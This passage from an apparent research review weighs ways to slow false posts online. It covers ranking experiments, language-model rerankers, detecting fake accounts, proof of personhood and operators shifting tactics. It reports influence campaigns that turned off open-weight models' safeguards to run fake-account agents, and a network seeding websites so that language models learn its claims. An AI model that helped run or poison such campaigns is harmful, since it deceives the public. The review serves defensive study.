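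The commercial cost looks small. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, which suggests that X's ranking was not maximising the time people spent there on desktop computers. Participants rated their experiences slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly among people whose feeds contained added news or stereotype-challenging posts.

Both experiments show that a ranking objective can change how people feel about their opponents, but neither counted false posts, so they don't show whether it can slow a rumour. The nearest evidence on low-credibility content is weaker. Li and Gao's gate, which favours posts likely to draw replies, reduced such content's share of exposure by a few per cent in a simulation, and the 2020 experiment that removed untrustworthy sources did not change any of the beliefs the researchers measured. A ranker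 that scores wording can also miss false claims. For example, a post that expressed sympathy for the Southport families and then repeated the false name might score well for compassion.

### Language models as rankers

A language model can both judge the content of a post and predict reactions to it. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, tested what happens when such models reorder YouTube's recommendations. They used the viewing records of 97 Americans and reconstructed the 30 sidebar videos that YouTube offered after each video watched. Three language models reordered those lists under two prompts. One prompt asked only for a good match with the person's last ten videos. The other also asked for a wider range of topics and political views, and for conspiratorial or extreme political videos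 to be ranked lower.

The main analysis covers people with right-leaning histories, because the data contained few left-leaning ones. The table gives the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above a randomly chosen other video, so 0.5 means the ranking neither favoured nor penalised such videos.

| Ranking | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
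| Match the person's history | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Match the history, with the extra instructions | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Asking only for personalisation therefore led two of the three models to rank extreme videos higher. Such videos took 20% of the top five places in YouTube's order and 35% on those two models, with higher places counting for more. With the extra instructions, the figure was 10% to 15% on all three models. Ghasemian and colleagues cannot tell why GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently. When they explicitly asked it to favour partisan content, it declined 590 of 600 requests, so its safety training may also have affected its answers to milder prompts.

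The extra instructions removed most of the gain in relevance, though the lists still matched people's later viewing at least as well as YouTube's. That is a low bar, because YouTube does not rank by similarity and its order scored no better than chance on this measure. Human annotators agreed with the automated labels on only 62% of the videos labeled conspiratorial or extreme, and a ranker with a similar error rate would demote many legitimate videos. Nobody in this study used the reordered lists.

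Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) reported a gain with older models in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*. In one test, the share of harmless videos among the first five rose from 70.5% to 90.5%. But only a tenth of the videos in those lists were supposed to be harmful, so a random order would already have put about 90% harmless videos at the top. The low starting figure is therefore puzzling, and the size of the gain is uncertain.

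Their method would also take a lot of computation, because the model compares every video with every other. A list of 20 has 190 pairs, but the 1,500 or so posts that X considers each time a user opens the app have more than 1.1 million, so the method would be practical only for a short list. Scoring each post once, as Piccardi and colleagues did, would let a platform reuse the score for every viewer.

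Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generate What You Can Trust*, change the recommender itself so that it favours credible items. They note that deleting unreliable articles from the training data makes recommendations less accurate, because someone who reads dubious health stories is still showing an interest in health. Their system represents each item as a short series of codes, trained to separate reliable items from unreliable ones. It then reduces the influence of an unreliable item's last code, which mostly carries details, and keeps the earlier codes, which carry its topic. They report more credible recommendations with high accuracy on three datasets. However, the system requires labels showing which training items are unreliable, and new rumours don't have them.

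### Limits on the models that write posts and run accounts

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can train it to refuse requests, and can monitor what customers do with it. Refusal works less well here, because a request for 50 friendly comments about a candidate may come from a legitimate campaign. Monitoring can reveal the pattern across many requests. OpenAI's own account of the Russian and Iranian campaigns it disrupted in October 2026, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers the operators' internal reporting as well as what they published. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writes that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. A social media platform could not have detected that work, because nobody posted it. The drawback of monitoring is that a private company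 inspects its customers' requests, including those of campaigners and satirists who have done nothing wrong.

Neither control works on open-weight models, because anyone can download them, remove their safeguards and run them on private computers. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a news report, describes influence campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel that used Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. US officials said that the campaigns were crude and that in most cases the operators had turned off the models' safeguards.

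*AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the New York Times's reporting on these campaigns, says nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans. It does not show how many of them saw or believed the posts. An Israeli company, IntelEye, used a DeepSeek model to run thousands of accounts that commented on Israel's coming election, which its co-founder called a safety experiment. Meta removed most of the accounts, so a platform can still act when the model's developer can't.

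Schroeder and Badji (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, say there is no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They reserve "swarm" for systems of agents that coordinate, persist and adapt, not centrally managed networks of fake personas, so campaigns of a few hundred clumsy agents don't contradict their claim.

If bot operators can switch to an open-weight model, perfect refusal by every other model prevents only the extra exposures those models would have added. For example, if bots add 40,000 exposures with the best closed model and 30,000 with an open one, refusal prevents 10,000. This benefit would shrink as open models improved.

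### Detecting accounts and proving that a person runs them

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, want platforms to scan continuously for coordination that is statistically unlikely among independent people, and to let outsiders audit the results. Because the scans look at how accounts behave, no one has to judge whether a post is true. They describe detection as an arms race in which defenders can at best make attacks more expensive.

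*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) refers to X's takedown of a network of 200,000 accounts. But the number of deleted accounts doesn't measure how many exposures the takedown prevented, because accounts that nobody followed, and whose engagement the ranking system ignored, may have produced almost none.

The main drawback of detectors is that they make errors. On a platform with 100 million human users, a detector that wrongly flags one person in a thousand would flag 100,000 people. Schroeder and colleagues also propose a gentler penalty, giving fake engagement less weight when ranking posts, much like the defence that worked in Li and colleagues' simulation. People flagged by mistake could still post and argue, but their likes would stop promoting other posts. Platforms may be reluctant, however, because fake accounts inflate the activity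 figures that bring in revenue.

Proof of personhood requires each account to be tied to a real, distinct person. An operator who wants 10,000 accounts would then need 10,000 people's credentials. Schroeder and colleagues favour stronger checks but call them "no panacea". Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous. A platform could reduce these harms by verifying people without publishing their names and by repeating the checks to catch stolen accounts.

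Even a perfect proof-of-personhood check would leave much of the problem unsolved. The supersharers in the 2020 voter panel were real people, as were the influencers in Romania. A verified user can also hand an account to an AI agent or post text that a campaign's AI system wrote. In the worked example, the check could prevent at most the 40,000 exposures that depend on bots.

### AI tools on the user's side

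Users could filter or reorder their feeds without waiting for a platform to act. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes an earlier tool that reordered feeds by any of 78 qualities, such as wisdom and usefulness. People may not know how to describe the feed they want, so *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested an AI interviewer that asks about refinements and borderline cases and then builds a feed from the answers. In comparisons with a baseline feed, 48% favoured the interview feed, 29% favoured the baseline and 23% were neutral. A simpler version did no better than the baseline. Schroeder and colleagues propose "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from swarms and let users hide them. Swarm operators could try to corrupt such tools with false reports against genuine critics.

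These tools help only the people who install them, which limits their effect on the spread. Suppose 5% of users adopt a filter that halves their exposure to untrustworthy sources. Total exposure falls by 2.5% if adopters are typical, but they probably aren't. On Facebook in 2020, 23% of accounts received 80% of such exposure. If all the adopters came from the other 77%, total exposure would fall by less than 1%.

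A personal AI tool also follows its user's wishes. Ghasemian and colleagues' results suggest that a tool told only to match a person's tastes could show more conspiracy videos to someone who already watches them. A supersharer would have no reason to give the tool different instructions.

### Where should the work start?

One argument for starting with ranking is that it affects every post, whoever wrote it. Stray and colleagues add that a platform can apply a new ranker to all its users indefinitely, whereas most other ways of reducing polarisation reach each person once. They expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects than their experiment did, because less polarised users would share less polarising posts and creators would adapt to the new rules. Those further effects are plausible but untested, the effects they measured are small, and only the companies can make such a change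 for everyone.

Others would start with AI-run accounts because they are becoming more numerous and more convincing. Schroeder and colleagues worry about agents that keep stable identities, tailor their messages to each community and test thousands of variations. They argue that AI can help overcome the limits on cost and speed that the human operators of Russia's 2016 campaign faced. DiResta agrees that AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of propaganda, but says whether this changes public opinion remains an open question.

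Opinion may be the wrong thing to measure. Jackson and Hendrix write that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead aim to change what they talk about. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whom Jackson interviewed, have traced fabricated stories about President Zelensky from social media into Google searches. Fake accounts could change what people talk about without changing the results of any survey of political attitudes.

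A third view is that technical fixes would achieve little, because most people rarely see misleading content and those who do often seek it out. Stray and colleagues accept part of this. They chose to add constructive posts partly because reducing something few people see may have little effect, and they say better algorithms alone will not end polarisation. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that domestic politicians are among the most prolific sources of misleading information and may not want to restrict tools that help them. But politicians' reach also depends on ranking, and hiding their posts helped the X users in Jaidka and colleagues' experiment.

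The best place to start slowing false posts is probably how ranking systems count engagement. Discounting fake engagement would weaken AI-run accounts whichever model wrote their posts, and mistakes would harm genuine users less than deletion would. This would do little to slow false stories that many real people want to share. Platforms would need to change what the ranking rewards to slow those stories, and there is still little evidence that this reduces their spread.

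### What operators and users do after a fix

Fixing one component can move a problem elsewhere, which researchers call displacement. In the worked example, deleting the bots prevents 40,000 exposures if their operator gives up, but only 20,000 if the operator hires people who recover half of those exposures. Deleting the bots would still prevent more exposures than a 10% cut in resharing unless the operator recovered more than 81% of the 40,000.

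Operators of influence campaigns already use channels that social media feed rankers and bot detectors don't cover. On 20 October 2026 a fake video accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated claims from the video, which had links to Russia. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that attract few human readers, apparently so that language models will learn from them. Neither case proves that changes to social media pushed operators into these channels, because they might have tried them anyway.

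Language models also make it easier to adapt to a new ranking rule. Li and Gao's gate relies on the effort of writing a reply, which hardly matters to an operator whose agents can write thousands. If platforms rewarded calm and constructive wording, the same agents could write that way.

Users can also move to other platforms, as some did to TikTok and YouTube when Meta gave them a chronological feed in 2020. Stray and colleagues partly avoided this by changing three platforms at once. Their figures add up to a drop of only about 15 seconds a day in total time on the three, so users had little time to move elsewhere. The researchers could not change or observe what people did on their phones.

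An experiment that compares forums with and without a fake-comment detector can overstate the detector's effect if operators move their comments to the forums without it. Suppose operators post 2,000 fake comments a day across 100 forums, and the platform introduces a new detector in a random half of them. Fake comments fall from 1,000 to 400 a day in those forums and rise from 1,000 to 1,300 in the others. Comparing the two halves suggests that the detector removes 900 comments a day, but the total has fallen by only 300. Counting fake comments across all 100 forums would reveal the shift between forums, but not any comments that operators moved to another platform.
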